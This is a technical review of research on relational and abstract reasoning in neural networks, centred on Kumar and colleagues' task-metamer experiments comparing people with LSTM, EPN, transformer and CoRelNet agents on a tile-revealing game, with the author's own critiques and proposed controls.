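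Freezing the encoder at its random starting weights did not hurt the relational networks on the four basic tasks. They still applied their rules to new characters, which agrees with the ESBN's results with a random projection. The architecture already distinguishes "same" from "different", so only the decision stage had to learn which pattern of matches goes with which answer.

A harder test withheld relations as well as objects. In one version of RMTS, the networks trained on triplets with the patterns AAA, ABA and BAA, then had to match triplets with the patterns ABC and AAB. CoRelNet was nearly perfect on this task and on a version of identity rules with rows of four, in which it trained on rows with at most two distinct objects and was tested on rows with three.

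CoRelNet's accuracy dropped when the researchers also removed both the ABAA and ABAB patterns from training, but not when they removed only one of them. Kerg and colleagues suspect that the network can handle new patterns only if the training patterns contain the elements needed to build them. The bottleneck makes a rule independent of the objects, but the network still has to learn from examples which combinations of matches matter.

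### How many examples the Abstractor needs

Altabaa and colleagues mostly tested how quickly their Abstractor learns rather than how well it handles new objects. One of their tasks comes from the card game SET, in which each card has a colour, number, pattern and shape. Three cards form a "set" if each attribute is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. The networks had to decide whether three pictured cards formed a set.

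The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than CoRelNet, PrediNet or an MLP. Altabaa and colleagues credit this to its ability to compare several attributes separately, which CoRelNet lacks. They also built a reference network that received the correct comparisons as 12 same-or-different answers, one for each of four attributes in each of three pairs of cards. An Abstractor whose heads had each first learned to compare one attribute came fairly close to this reference, though it worked from pictures.

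Another task was to sort ten objects drawn from a set of 48. Each object combined one of 4 values on a first attribute with one of 12 on a second, and the values of each attribute had an arbitrary order. The Abstractor learned from far fewer sequences than a standard transformer of similar size. It also beat a control network that was identical except that it used ordinary attention instead of relational cross-attention, so the advantage came from relational cross-attention and not from the extra layers around it.

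Altabaa and colleagues also pre-trained the Abstractor and the transformer on 3,000 sequences with the order of the first attribute shuffled. The Abstractor then learned the original task much faster, but the transformer did not benefit.

A transformer with an added Abstractor was more accurate throughout training than a plain transformer with about as many parameters on five kinds of school mathematics problem, including solving equations and expanding polynomials. The sorting and mathematics tests show that the design needs less training data, but they used new arrangements of familiar objects or symbols, so they give little evidence about how it handles objects absent from training.

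### Ordinary networks that learn equality

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, found that ordinary networks, given enough data, can apply abstract rules to items that never appeared in training. These networks had no similarity matrix or separate memory, so relational designs are not the only way to learn such rules.

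In the first experiment, an MLP with one hidden layer received two vectors of ten random numbers and had to decide whether they were the same. It saw no pair twice. After a little over 1,000 examples, it was almost perfect on new vectors.

The second experiment returned to the ABA pattern. The researchers trained an LSTM on all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 items, with no examples of wrong sequences. A standard language model can only choose among symbols it was trained to produce, so they had the LSTM output a vector and took the nearest item as its answer. Given a new item x, the LSTM had to produce any other item and then x again. It learned to do this, but only after tens of thousands of presentations, long after it had mastered the training items.

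The third task was hierarchical equality, which is close to RMTS. The network receives two pairs and decides whether both show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the items match within both pairs or differ within both. An MLP with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples, and one with a single hidden layer needed nearly 100,000.

Geiger and colleagues then reused a network that had learned only simple equality. They applied it to the first pair, to the second pair, and then to the two results. This combination scored above chance on hierarchical equality without any training on it, and became nearly perfect within 2,000 further examples. But the researchers had arranged the three comparisons by hand, so part of this gain came from that built-in structure.

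They also prove a limit on what such a network can learn. Its output changes continuously with its input, so if it firmly classifies a vector and its exact copy as the same, it must also classify some very slightly different pairs as the same. One solution adds up the differences between two vectors and answers "same" if the total is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it would wrongly treat 0.50 and 0.54 as equal. A smaller threshold reduces the error but cannot remove it. This hardly matters for randomly chosen vectors, which are almost never that close.

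### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The ordinary networks succeeded on new items partly because the researchers represented the items as random vectors. These vectors use every input unit, so a new one passes only through trained weights, whereas a new syllable in the older networks used some untrained weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also say that this result requires inputs that spread each item over many units.

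But the rivals in Webb and colleagues' ESBN study also received distributed inputs, so representation cannot be the whole explanation. The amount and variety of training data also differed enormously between the studies. Geiger and colleagues trained their equality network on a stream of random ten-dimensional vectors, while the hardest conditions in the ESBN study provided only two or five pictures of 1,024 pixels each. Two points in a large space fit countless rules besides equality, and little in an ordinary network favors the right one.

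On relations between pairs, the ESBN reached 95% after training on 480 distinct problems, while the MLP needed over 20,000 examples. The comparison is rough because the inputs differed and the ESBN went through its problems up to 200 times, but it is consistent with the RN's recovery with more data. In the relational designs, an assumption built into the network seems to substitute for variety in the training set. Later experiments vary the diversity of the data directly.

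Training settings may also affect the ranking. Geiger and colleagues reported the best of many settings, averaged over 20 runs, whereas Webb and colleagues used one learning rate for all their main comparisons. The learning rate and the scale of the initial weights influence how much training changes a network's hidden layer, and Tong and Pehlevan showed that this change affects how many symbols an MLP needs to learn equality. Some of the rival models might have done better with other settings, although nobody has shown that tuning would close the gap at two or five objects.

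The order among ordinary networks is not fixed either. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), MLPs learned relational tasks from psychology with less computation than transformers and generalised better to out-of-distribution tests. The benchmark, an MLP with a relational bottleneck, did well when its dot products suited the task but could fail when they did not, much as CoRelNet did on colour/shape.

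All these tests also made the objects easy to compare, because each object was presented separately and all copies of it were identical. Kerg and colleagues removed the second advantage by giving the characters background colours that the networks had to ignore. Relational networks with random encoders then did poorly, since two copies of a character on different backgrounds no longer had the same embedding. Networks with trained encoders did not reliably do well either, and often needed a strong penalty on large embedding values.

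The difficulty disappeared for CoRelNet when the researchers presented the shapes and colours as separate pictures. The irrelevant comparisons then always occupied the same places in the similarity matrix, so the decision stage could learn to ignore them. Accuracy on same–different stayed close to perfect as the number of withheld shapes rose. A network that uses a similarity matrix can therefore learn to ignore an irrelevant item more easily than an irrelevant feature of a relevant item. When the input is a whole image, the network also has to find the objects before it can compare them.

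## Task metamers: matching the statistics and removing the rule

Kumar and colleagues built task metamers for the tile-revealing game, which are boards that match the statistics of the rule-made boards but are not generated from the rule. They used them to compare people with four kinds of network. A player who depends on the rule should do worse on the metamers than on the rule-made boards. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are lights with different spectra that look the same.

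### The game and its score

A board has 7 × 7 tiles, which all start white except for one red tile. Clicking a white tile turns it red or blue. The player finishes the board by finding every red tile, and aims to uncover as few blue tiles as possible. An agent chooses among 49 actions, one for each tile. It earns 1 point for a red tile and 10 for the last red tile, and it loses 1 point for a blue tile and 2 for choosing a tile already uncovered.

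If a player knows that the red shape is symmetric about the middle column and finds a red tile two columns left of the middle, they can infer that there is also a red tile in the same row, two columns right of the middle.

The number of blue tiles would be a poor score by itself, because some boards are harder than others. Kumar and colleagues therefore compared each player with a simple program, the nearest-neighbour heuristic, which clicks at random on white tiles next to red ones. They ran the program 1,000 times on every board and calculated

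$$z = \frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where b is the number of blue tiles the player uncovered, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the program's results on the same board. If the program uncovers 12 blue tiles on average with a standard deviation of 3, a player who uncovers 6 scores −2. Lower scores are better. The program uses the fact that red tiles tend to touch but knows nothing about shapes, so a score below zero suggests that the player has learned more than that. It could still be a more detailed statistic rather than the rule.

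The game builds on an earlier one whose boards hid rectangles and letters. In *Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?*, Markant and Gureckis (2012) found more support for the idea that people gather information to reduce uncertainty regardless of cost than for the idea that they weigh the costs. People who played the newer game that way would uncover some blue tiles just to learn the shape, so their scores may understate how well they grasp the rule.

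### Making the metamers

For each rule, Kumar and colleagues trained an MLP with three layers of 49 units. Its input was a board that followed the rule, with one tile hidden, and it had to reproduce the whole board. Training lasted up to 4,000 passes through the boards, and the networks typically reached 95% to 99% accuracy.

They then used the network's predictions to generate new boards by Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing examples from a complicated distribution:

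1. Colour every tile red or blue at random, with equal probability.
2. Hide one tile and let the network estimate the probability that it is red, given the other 48.
3. Colour the tile red with that probability, and otherwise blue.
4. Do the same for all the other tiles in random order, which completes one sweep.
5. Keep the board after 20 sweeps.

If the network gives a tile a 90% chance of being red, for instance, the tile turns red nine times out of ten. The result affects later tiles in the sweep, so patterns gradually emerge from the random start.

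Twenty sweeps of the 49 tiles make 980 updates. As evidence that this is enough, Kumar and colleagues cite a result that a random walk on n tiles takes well over ¼ n log n steps before its starting point stops mattering. For 49 tiles, that formula gives about 48 steps with natural logarithms (they give about 20), and 980 is far above either figure. But the result applies to a walk in which all patterns are equally likely, and sampling from strongly patterned boards can take longer to settle.

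The metamers can break the rule because the small network's predictions are only approximate, and because the sampling starts from random boards unlike any the network trained on. A perfect predictor would have to use the symmetry, since a hidden tile away from the axis of a symmetry board always has the same colour as its mirror image.

### Which statistics match

Kumar and colleagues checked three statistics. The first-order statistic subtracts the count of blue tiles from the count of red ones. The second-order statistic is the number of neighbouring pairs with matching colours minus the number without. The third-order statistic does the same for triples, each made up of a tile, its neighbour and its neighbour's neighbour. If s_i is 1 for a red tile and −1 for a blue one, the first two are

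$$S_1=\sum_i s_i, \qquad S_2=\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} s_i s_j$$

These statistics can be equal for a board that contains a rectangle and one that doesn't. For example, one board could have four red tiles in a straight line, which is a rectangle one tile wide, and the other could have four in an L, with both shapes away from the edge. Each board has 4 red and 45 blue tiles, so S₁ is −41. Each also has 84 neighbouring pairs, 10 of which join a red tile to a blue one, so S₂ is 74 − 10 = 64.

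In the 2023 study, the metamers for six of the eight rules did not differ significantly from the rule-made boards on any of the three statistics. The pyramid and symmetry metamers differed significantly in the second- and third-order statistics, so a difference in performance on those two rules could partly reflect a difference in simple statistics.

### The first version: chains, trees and loops

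*Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and called the control boards a "null" distribution. The rule-made boards were chains, trees or loops. A small grammar began with one tile and extended a chain in a straight line, added branches to a tree or added linked 2 × 2 squares to a loop, with a one-half probability of stopping after each addition. The network used to generate the null boards was trained on every board the grammar could produce and reached about 99% accuracy. None of the three statistics differed significantly between the rule-made and null boards.

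Twenty-five people played 24 rule-made boards each, and another 25 played 24 null boards each. LSTM agents trained on one set or the other for a million episodes. People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the rule-made boards, while the agents uncovered fewer on the null boards.

People beat these agents on both sets, though, so the agents may have been weak players. They did worse than even the nearest-neighbour heuristic, and their fully connected first layers contained no information about which tiles were neighbours. When the researchers replaced the first layer with a convolutional one, which looks at small neighbourhoods, the agent beat the heuristic. It also beat people on the null boards, but people still did better on the rule-made boards.

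The new layer gave the network fewer adjustable weights, so the improvement came from a more suitable architecture, not from greater capacity. The agent played better with this architecture, but the rule-made boards were no easier for it than the null boards.

Three other results suggest that people were using the rules:

- **Null boards that fit the grammar.** Some null boards happened to have a shape that the grammar could have produced. People did significantly better on these than on the other null boards, but the agents did not. Both kinds of board came from the same sampling procedure, so a quirk of that procedure can't easily explain the difference.
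- **Success within a board.** A player first has to find out which shape a board contains and can then follow its rule. People chose red tiles more often in the second half of a rule-made board than in the first, but showed no such improvement on null boards. The agents improved during null boards and got worse during rule-made ones.
- **Success across boards.** People improved over the 24 boards in both conditions, but significantly more on the rule-made boards.

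In one chain, people stopped making mistakes once they had seen enough tiles to recognise the straight line, but the agents still chose tiles beside it.

### People and the LSTM on eight rules

The 2023 study tested eight rules separately. Four of them (copy, symmetry, rectangle and connected) are based on ideas in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about patterns that are difficult for simple early networks.

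| Board type | How the rule places the red tiles |
|---|---|
| Copy | A random 3 × 3 pattern appears twice, without overlap |
| Symmetry | A shape grows on both sides of a row or column that serves as its mirror axis |
| Rectangle | Two random corners define a rectangle |
| Connected | A closed loop surrounds a small random blue shape |
| Tree | Branches grow at right angles and never fill a 2 × 2 square |
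| Pyramid | Rows narrow from a base of 7, 5 or 3 tiles to a single tile, in any of four orientations |
| Cross | Two lines cross at right angles, either upright or diagonal |
| Zigzag | Lines of equal length alternate between horizontal and vertical |

Each rule had its own metamer set, making 16 sets of boards in all. Kumar and colleagues recruited 800 people online, 50 for each set, and had each person play 24 boards. Players received a short introduction but no training. They saw their points on the screen, but the points did not affect their pay. They had to find every red tile before moving on, which gave them a reason to avoid wasted clicks.

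The LSTM agents, by contrast, trained for two million episodes on a single set of boards and then played unseen boards from the same set. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply 15 agents per set.

Training used the advantage actor-critic method. At each step, the network outputs a probability for every tile and an estimate V of the points still to come. If it then earns R points, the difference R − V is the advantage of the tile it chose. A positive advantage makes the same choice more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Nothing else in training rewards finding the rule, so training does not favor the rule over another strategy that earns as many points.

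The researchers also searched for good training settings separately for each set, using up to 600 trials or 80 hours, so the agents on rule-made boards were not trained with settings chosen for metamers.

The next table shows the results pooled over all eight board types. A negative t means the first group in the comparison did better.

| Comparison | t | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on rule-made boards vs people on metamers | −13.81 | < 0.001 | Better on rule-made boards |
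| LSTM on metamers vs LSTM on rule-made boards | −4.89 | < 0.001 | Better on metamers |
| People vs LSTM, both on rule-made boards | −13.18 | < 0.001 | People better |
| LSTM vs people, both on metamers | −0.95 | 0.341 | No significant difference |

The LSTM beat people on seven of the eight metamer sets, but it lost so heavily on the cross metamers that the overall difference was not significant in the pooled test. This result does not support the claim in the published paper's introduction that neural networks did significantly better than people on metamers.

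On the rule-made boards, the supplementary tables of Kumar and colleagues' preprint show that people did significantly better than the LSTM on five of the eight types (copy, rectangle, connected, pyramid and zigzag). The LSTM did significantly better on trees, and there was no significant difference on symmetry or cross. The text therefore needs correcting where it reports that people beat the LSTM on every type except cross. People still had a clear advantage when the types were pooled.

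### Where the pattern breaks

People did significantly better with the rule than without it on every type except symmetry (p = 0.354). Kumar and colleagues suggest that symmetry may be harder to recognise in this game. The axis can be almost any row or column, and the player has to locate it from a few uncovered tiles.

The LSTM scored higher on the metamers than on the rule-made boards for copy, symmetry, connected and pyramid. Its scores on the two sets did not differ significantly for trees and zigzags. For rectangles and crosses, it scored significantly higher on the rule-made boards.

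On crosses, the LSTM gained more from the rule than people did. It was about as good as people on the rule-made crosses and far worse on the metamers, as the study's logic predicts for a player that has learned the rule. It might instead have learned some statistic of crosses that the metamers fail to reproduce. Kumar and colleagues write in their author summary that people typically use abstraction and networks typically use pattern matching. Under either explanation of the cross result, that description fits the average better than the individual rules.

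The rectangle result is weaker. The LSTM did better on rectangles than on their metamers, but people still beat it on the rectangles by a wide margin.

### The EPN, the transformer and CoRelNet

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with an EPN, a vision-style transformer and CoRelNet, three designs that earlier work had linked to abstraction. Because these networks can take longer to train, they trained them for eight million episodes instead of two million. They also tuned settings specific to the EPN and the transformer, choosing EPN memories of 5 to 40 past steps and transformers with 2 to 9 blocks, depending on the set of boards.

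All three did significantly better on metamers than on rule-made boards when the results were pooled:

| Design | Training episodes | t, metamers vs rule-made boards | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 million | −4.89 | < 0.001 |
| EPN | 8 million | −5.07 | < 0.001 |
| Vision-style transformer | 8 million | −8.91 | < 0.001 |
| CoRelNet | 8 million | −3.50 | < 0.001 |

These values are not a reliable way to rank the designs. A t value depends on both the size of the difference and how much the scores vary, so the transformer's larger value does not necessarily mean that it lost more points on rule-made boards.

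The plain LSTM also typically outperformed the other three agents, although it had a quarter of the training. Kumar and colleagues note that this agrees with other work in which ordinary recurrent agents were hard to beat at meta-reinforcement learning. In this game, none of the other agents' mechanisms (a memory of past events, attention between tiles and a similarity matrix) produced an overall preference for rule-made boards.

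The results for individual rules are less uniform. The next table shows the set on which each kind of player did significantly better.

| Board type | People | LSTM | EPN | Transformer | CoRelNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Rule | Metamers | Metamers | Metamers | Metamers |
| Symmetry | Neither | Metamers | Metamers | Metamers | Rule |
| Rectangle | Rule | Rule | Metamers | Metamers | Metamers |
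| Connected | Rule | Metamers | Rule | Rule | Rule |
| Tree | Rule | Neither | Metamers | Rule | Metamers |
| Pyramid | Rule | Metamers | Rule | Metamers | Metamers |
| Cross | Rule | Rule | Metamers | Metamers | Metamers |
| Zigzag | Rule | Neither | Metamers | Metamers | Metamers |

The EPN, the transformer and CoRelNet each performed better on metamers for six types, but not the same six. For connected loops, all three performed better on the rule-made boards, while the LSTM performed better on the metamers. The reverse was true for rectangles and crosses. Architecture therefore seems to affect which rules an agent benefits from, even though none of these architectures benefited from rules in general. The mixed results also make it unlikely that the metamers of a given type are easier for every network, though they may be easier for particular designs.

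Copy was the only rule for which all four networks did better on the metamers. It may be especially hard because a player has to work out where the second pattern starts and then match each of its nine tiles with the corresponding tile in the first. CoRelNet's matrix records whether any two tiles match, but the decision stage would still have to learn which matches belong together, which depends on the positions of the two patterns.

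Symmetry seems better suited to a similarity matrix, because each tile has to match one other tile. CoRelNet was the only network to do better on the rule-made symmetry boards. This result is suggestive, but it is one of eight, and the symmetry metamers are among those whose statistics did not fully match.

### Choices on half-finished boards

Because average scores do not show what a player was trying to do, Kumar and colleagues looked at individual choices by the LSTM on partly uncovered boards. Each board followed one of four rules on which the LSTM had done much worse than on the metamers. They showed each board to ten people who had just finished playing boards of the same type.

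| Rule | The LSTM's preferred choice | People's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | A tile that had to be blue | Most chose a tile that had to be red; the others chose tiles that could still be red |
| Pyramid | A tile below the base, where all tiles are blue | Most chose a tile that extended the base |
| Copy | A tile away from the place where the copy should be | All chose a tile near the copy, and half chose one that had to be red |
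| Connected | A tile that would not necessarily close the loop | All chose a tile that would close it |

On the symmetry board, the uncovered tiles already contained the information the agent needed to avoid its mistake, and most people used that information. These examples help explain the low scores, but they cannot show how often the agent makes such choices, because the researchers selected them from the rules with particularly large differences.

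### Agents that trained only on rule-made boards

In the main comparison, one group of agents trained on rule-made boards and another on metamers. The second group could have done better just because metamers are easier to learn from. To examine this, Kumar and colleagues tested agents on metamers after training them only on rule-made boards.

For some of the rules with the largest gaps between people and agents, these agents did at least as well on metamers as on new boards that followed the rule they had trained on, even though a network normally does best on the kind of material it trained on. An agent trained on a mixture of all eight rules, but never on metamers, did at least as well on the metamers for seven of the rules.

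This is stronger evidence than the main comparison that the agents had learned statistics common to both sets, because their performance should have dropped when the rule was removed if they had depended on it. The result does not rule out that metamers are easier to play as well as to learn, and the researchers acknowledge that the network that generated the metamers may have given them statistics that suit other networks.

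A lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the failure either, because the same architectures often did much better than people when they trained and played on metamers. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the networks were powerful enough but had a different inductive bias from people. They leave open whether a simple architecture could acquire the human bias from much richer training.

They also trained agents on one rule and tested them on another. Agents did about equally well on copy boards whichever rule they had trained on, so training on copy boards seems to have taught them little about copying. Agents trained on zigzag metamers did well on all the other metamer sets. These agents had evidently learned something that carried over to new kinds of board but did not depend on any of the eight rules.

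### The same problem in larger models

Language models can also answer accurately while using the wrong rule, and researchers can check for this by asking them to state the rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared models' answers to grid puzzles with the rules they stated. On text versions of the puzzles, OpenAI's o3 rivalled people in accuracy, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was incorrect or not the intended one. The models' rules often referred to individual cells, rows and columns, whereas people's more often referred to objects.

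Low accuracy can be misleading too. When the puzzles came as images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%. Asking a model to state its rule can therefore detect knowledge that grid accuracy would miss, although the stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer.

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, 2026) similarly found, across more than 1,000 training runs, that performance depended on the form of the answer. Small models could become quite accurate on puzzles like those in their training data, though larger and more varied training sets helped unevenly. By writing the rule as a program, models also found correct solutions that they missed when producing the grid directly.

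## What the metamer results can and cannot show

Most agents scored better on metamers than on boards made by a rule, which Kumar and colleagues took as a sign that the agents had learned statistics instead of the rule. This interpretation depends on how the researchers made the metamers and on what each agent could see and learn. Their published methods are detailed enough to test much of the interpretation by calculation, although the derivations that follow are not theirs.

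### How much of the rule survives in a metamer

According to Kumar and colleagues, the tile probabilities that the generating network learns contain all the relevant statistical information about the boards. This includes a rule such as symmetry, so the metamers break the rule largely because of the network's errors and the sampling.

Suppose every board is symmetric about its middle column. It then has 21 mirror pairs and seven tiles on the axis. Suppose also that the network gives a tile the colour of its mirror image, except for an error with probability ε. Whenever the sampling updates either tile of a pair, the pair matches afterwards with probability 1 − ε, whatever its state was before. If errors in different pairs are independent,

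$$P(\text{fully symmetric}) = (1-\varepsilon)^{21}$$

| Error per update | Pairs that match | Fully symmetric boards | Mismatched pairs per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 81% | 0.21 |
| 3% | 97% | 53% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 95% | 34% | 1.05 |

If 3% of the pairs break the symmetry rule, almost half the boards contain an error, but a player who relied on symmetry would still get about 97% of the pairs right. That player would score nearly as well on the metamers as on the rule-made boards. Similar scores on the two sets are therefore weak evidence that a player lacks the rule, unless the metamers break it badly.

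The real symmetry metamers may be better or worse than this. The study's symmetry boards have a varying axis and at most nine red tiles. A network that always predicted blue would get at least 40 of the 49 tiles right, or 82%. The generating networks' accuracy of 95% to 99% is therefore a poor measure of how often they matched mirror pairs.

Another possible explanation for people's similar scores on the symmetry boards and their metamers is that the metamers were symmetric enough for people to keep using the rule.

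Leftover symmetry can help explain a tie, such as the LSTM's on trees and zigzags if those metamers also stayed close to their rules. It can't explain why most agents did better on metamers, because errors in the pattern should make a rule-following player do worse.

### What the sampling adds

Even perfect predictions might not reproduce the rule's boards in the right proportions. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that, by a theorem of Hammersley, Clifford and Besag, predictions for single items determine the probabilities of whole sequences if the predictions are consistent with one another. The theorem also requires, roughly, that colours possible for each tile separately must also be possible together. Exact symmetry violates this condition, since two mirror tiles can each be red or blue but must match.

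In the 21-pair example, a perfect predictor copies the mirror tile, so the first update to a pair makes its tiles match, and no later update can change their colour. Sampling starts from random colours, so half the pairs end up red on average. If only a tenth of the pairs on the rule's boards were red, the sampled boards would all be symmetric but would contain far too much red.

The random start also forces the network to extrapolate. In this example, a random board has about a one-in-two-million chance of being symmetric, and the boards that follow the rule don't determine the right prediction for an asymmetric board.

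Learned predictions can also be inconsistent with one another. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (2021) gives a two-item example, restated here with tiles. Suppose the network makes tile 1 match tile 2 with 99% probability, but colours tile 2 at random regardless of tile 1. No distribution of boards has both properties. The tiles match 99% of the time if the sampling updates tile 1 last, 50% if it updates tile 2 last, and about 75% if the order is random.

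The sampling can still be meaningful without one consistent distribution. *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) points out that this lack doesn't matter when only a single query is of interest, and generating whole boards is a single query. The update order may still have affected the metamers, but probably not drastically on six of the eight rules, where Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference in the three simple statistics they checked.

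### Boards that suit networks

The metamers mostly lack regularities that the generating network could not learn. A small network can learn the remaining regularities from examples, which may make metamers easier for other networks too. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues described the null boards as easier for later networks to learn than the rule-made boards. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues wrote that they wanted the control boards to reflect the generating network's biases, and they acknowledged that this might give agents an advantage.

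They reply that the agents were powerful enough, since the same architectures often beat people on metamers. This is a good answer to the objection that the agents were too weak to learn anything complicated, but a poor one to the objection that metamers suit networks, because we would expect networks to do well on metamers if that were true.

Some agents trained only on rule-made boards did at least as well on metamers as on rule-made boards. This is a better reply, although metamers could still be easier to play.

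Another experiment instead used boards shaped by people's answers. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, showed people a 4 × 4 board with one tile hidden and asked which colour would make the board fit "a very simple rule". Each answer changed the board, which then went to another person with a different tile hidden. The researchers kept the 500 most probable boards, trained a network on them to more than 99% accuracy, and used the network to generate control boards.

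An LSTM agent trained only on boards made by people did significantly better on the control boards, while people did better on the boards made by people. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a different reinforcement learning method from the one in the tile study, so the reversal does not depend on one training algorithm or one board size. But a network made the control boards in both studies, so people and agents each did better on boards from their own kind of source. This fits both a preference for rules in people and statistics in agents, and a simple match between player and generator.

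The scoring could also favour one set of boards, because the z-score divides by a standard deviation that can differ between boards. A player who uncovers three fewer blue tiles than the nearest-neighbour heuristic scores −1 if that standard deviation is 3, but −2 if it is 1.5. This difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Kumar and colleagues also found the reversal in 2020 when they simply counted blue tiles.

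### What people already knew

People had no training on the boards but already knew concepts such as "rectangle", "cross" and "pyramid", whereas the agents had millions of practice episodes but none of these concepts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge may have made some boards easier for people. They use "inductive bias" to mean a preference that may be innate or learned, so this prior knowledge would not undermine their claim that people and agents had different biases.

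The difference cannot easily be attributed to the networks' architecture, because earlier training also shapes a network's biases, as Griffiths and colleagues stress. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) supports this with experiments in which standard networks did significantly worse when a task did not suit their architecture, but training on a rich enough range of related tasks could give them starting weights that overcame the limitation.

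It is unclear how much experience would be enough. Training on all eight rules together did not give an agent a general advantage on rule-made boards, but eight rules are very few compared with a lifetime of seeing shapes. Kumar and colleagues warned in 2020 that simple architectures might need an impractical amount of data to learn a bias towards rules.

### What CoRelNet could not see

CoRelNet had a more basic problem. As Kumar and colleagues describe their version, it takes dot products of the tiles' raw codes and passes the resulting matrix to two fully connected layers. Let the codes x be (1, 0, 0) for a covered tile, (0, 1, 0) for a red one and (0, 0, 1) for a blue one, and let P be the matrix that swaps red and blue. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix I,

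$$(Px_i)\cdot(Px_j) = x_i^\top P^\top P x_j = x_i\cdot x_j$$

Swapping red and blue across the board therefore leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, and with it the network's probability of choosing each tile.

The same proof works for any relabelling of the three states, so the matrix does not directly mark which tiles are covered. The covered tiles are often easy to infer, since most tiles are covered at the start, but telling red from blue can be harder. The table shows the top row of two boards that each hide a rectangle, with all other rows still covered.

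| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | red | covered | red | blue | covered | blue | covered |
| Board B | blue | covered | blue | red | covered | red | covered |

A rectangle that reaches the top row fills an unbroken stretch of it. On board A, the tile in column 2 must therefore be red and the tile in column 5 must be blue. On board B, these colors are swapped. CoRelNet has to choose each tile with the same probability on both boards. If the boards are equally common and it always picks one of these two tiles, it will be wrong half the time.

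On many boards, an agent could work out the colours from the layout, for example when red tiles form a compact shape and blue tiles surround it. It could also work out the colour of its latest tile from the reward, which the LSTM and the EPN receive as an input. The published description of CoRelNet does not list reward as an input.

The original CoRelNet in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* passes each item through an encoder before comparing items. If the encoder gave red tiles longer embeddings than blue ones, the diagonal of the similarity matrix would reveal the colours. The red–blue problem therefore applies to the version used in the metamer test, not to every network that uses similarities.

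The problem affects both metamers and rule-made boards, but it may do more harm on rule-made boards, where knowing the colour of one tile helps a player infer others. CoRelNet's poor result on rectangles is therefore weak evidence about whether a similarity matrix helps a network learn rules. For symmetry and connected loops, CoRelNet did better on the rule-made boards than on the metamers, so the problem did not hide every benefit.

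### What the transformer had to learn

The transformer could distinguish the colours, but its position codes initially contained no information about which tiles were neighbours. The LSTM and the EPN, by contrast, began with a convolutional layer like the one that improved the LSTM agent in the 2020 study.

Rearranging the 49 positions in the same arbitrary way on every board would turn a rectangle into a scatter of red tiles, and most people would be lost. But the transformer would learn just as well on average as before, because its starting state doesn't favor any arrangement. The same is true of CoRelNet's fully connected layers.

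The transformer therefore had to learn the grid before it could use a rule about rectangles. This may help explain why the LSTM typically outperformed it. It explains the transformer's better scores on metamers less convincingly, because metamers use the same grid. However, a rule such as copying probably depends more on exact positions than local statistics do.

### Learning from reward alone

All four designs learned only from points, so a failure could come from the training method instead of the architecture. An agent never receives the correct colours of the tiles it leaves covered. Kumar and colleagues also report that the LSTM discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step on every set of boards. A reward ten clicks away counted for about 35% of its value, which reduces the incentive to uncover a tile just to identify the shape.

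The Alchemy results are a reason to take this seriously, because extra training tasks were enough to bring a transformer close to the ideal observer. The tile study also includes a network that learned by prediction, the small one that generated the metamers. But its high accuracy can't be fairly compared with the agents' accuracy, because it had to fill in only one hidden tile at a time.

Another uncertainty is how many times the researchers trained each agent. The LSTM's scores on the cross boards and their metamers differ by t = 164.9, with 15 scores in each group. For two groups of size n, the difference in standard deviations is

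$$d = t\sqrt{2/n} = 164.9\sqrt{2/15} \approx 60$$

Separately trained agents would need remarkably similar scores to produce a difference of 60 standard deviations. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with photographs, by contrast, many training runs fell short of the top score even with the best settings. According to the tile study's methods section, the selected model trained for two million episodes and then played the test boards. The 15 scores may therefore come from one trained network that played the boards 15 times.

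If so, the small p values show that each network's result is repeatable, but not that another network of the same design would give the same result. The overall tendency would still be credible, because it appeared in four designs and in the 2020 and 2022 studies. The differences between designs on particular rules would be much less credible, because they could reflect chance in training.

### Controls that would settle these points

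A procedure without a neural network could generate simple metamers. It would start from a rule-made board, swap a random red tile with a random blue one, and keep the swap only if the second- and third-order statistics stayed within a narrow range. After many swaps, the board would have the same number of red tiles and similar local patterns. If agents still did better on these boards, the generating network could not be the reason. If they did worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might be using a statistic that the swaps had not preserved.

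*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) describes a Metropolis–Hastings sampler as a possible solution to inconsistent predictions. The sampler scores the whole board and accepts or rejects each proposed change, so the boards would come from one well-defined distribution. However, the scores would still come from a network and might still be higher for boards that suit networks.

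The other doubts call for different controls:

| Doubt | Control | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Metamers may still mostly follow the rule | Break a chosen number of mirror pairs on symmetry boards | A player who depends on the rule should get steadily worse as more pairs break |
| People know the shapes already | Use rules without familiar names, and train agents on many other rules first | If the gap shrinks, prior experience explains part of it |
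| CoRelNet cannot identify colours | Add one permanently red and one permanently blue tile to its input as colour labels | If it now benefits from more rules, the missing colours held it back |
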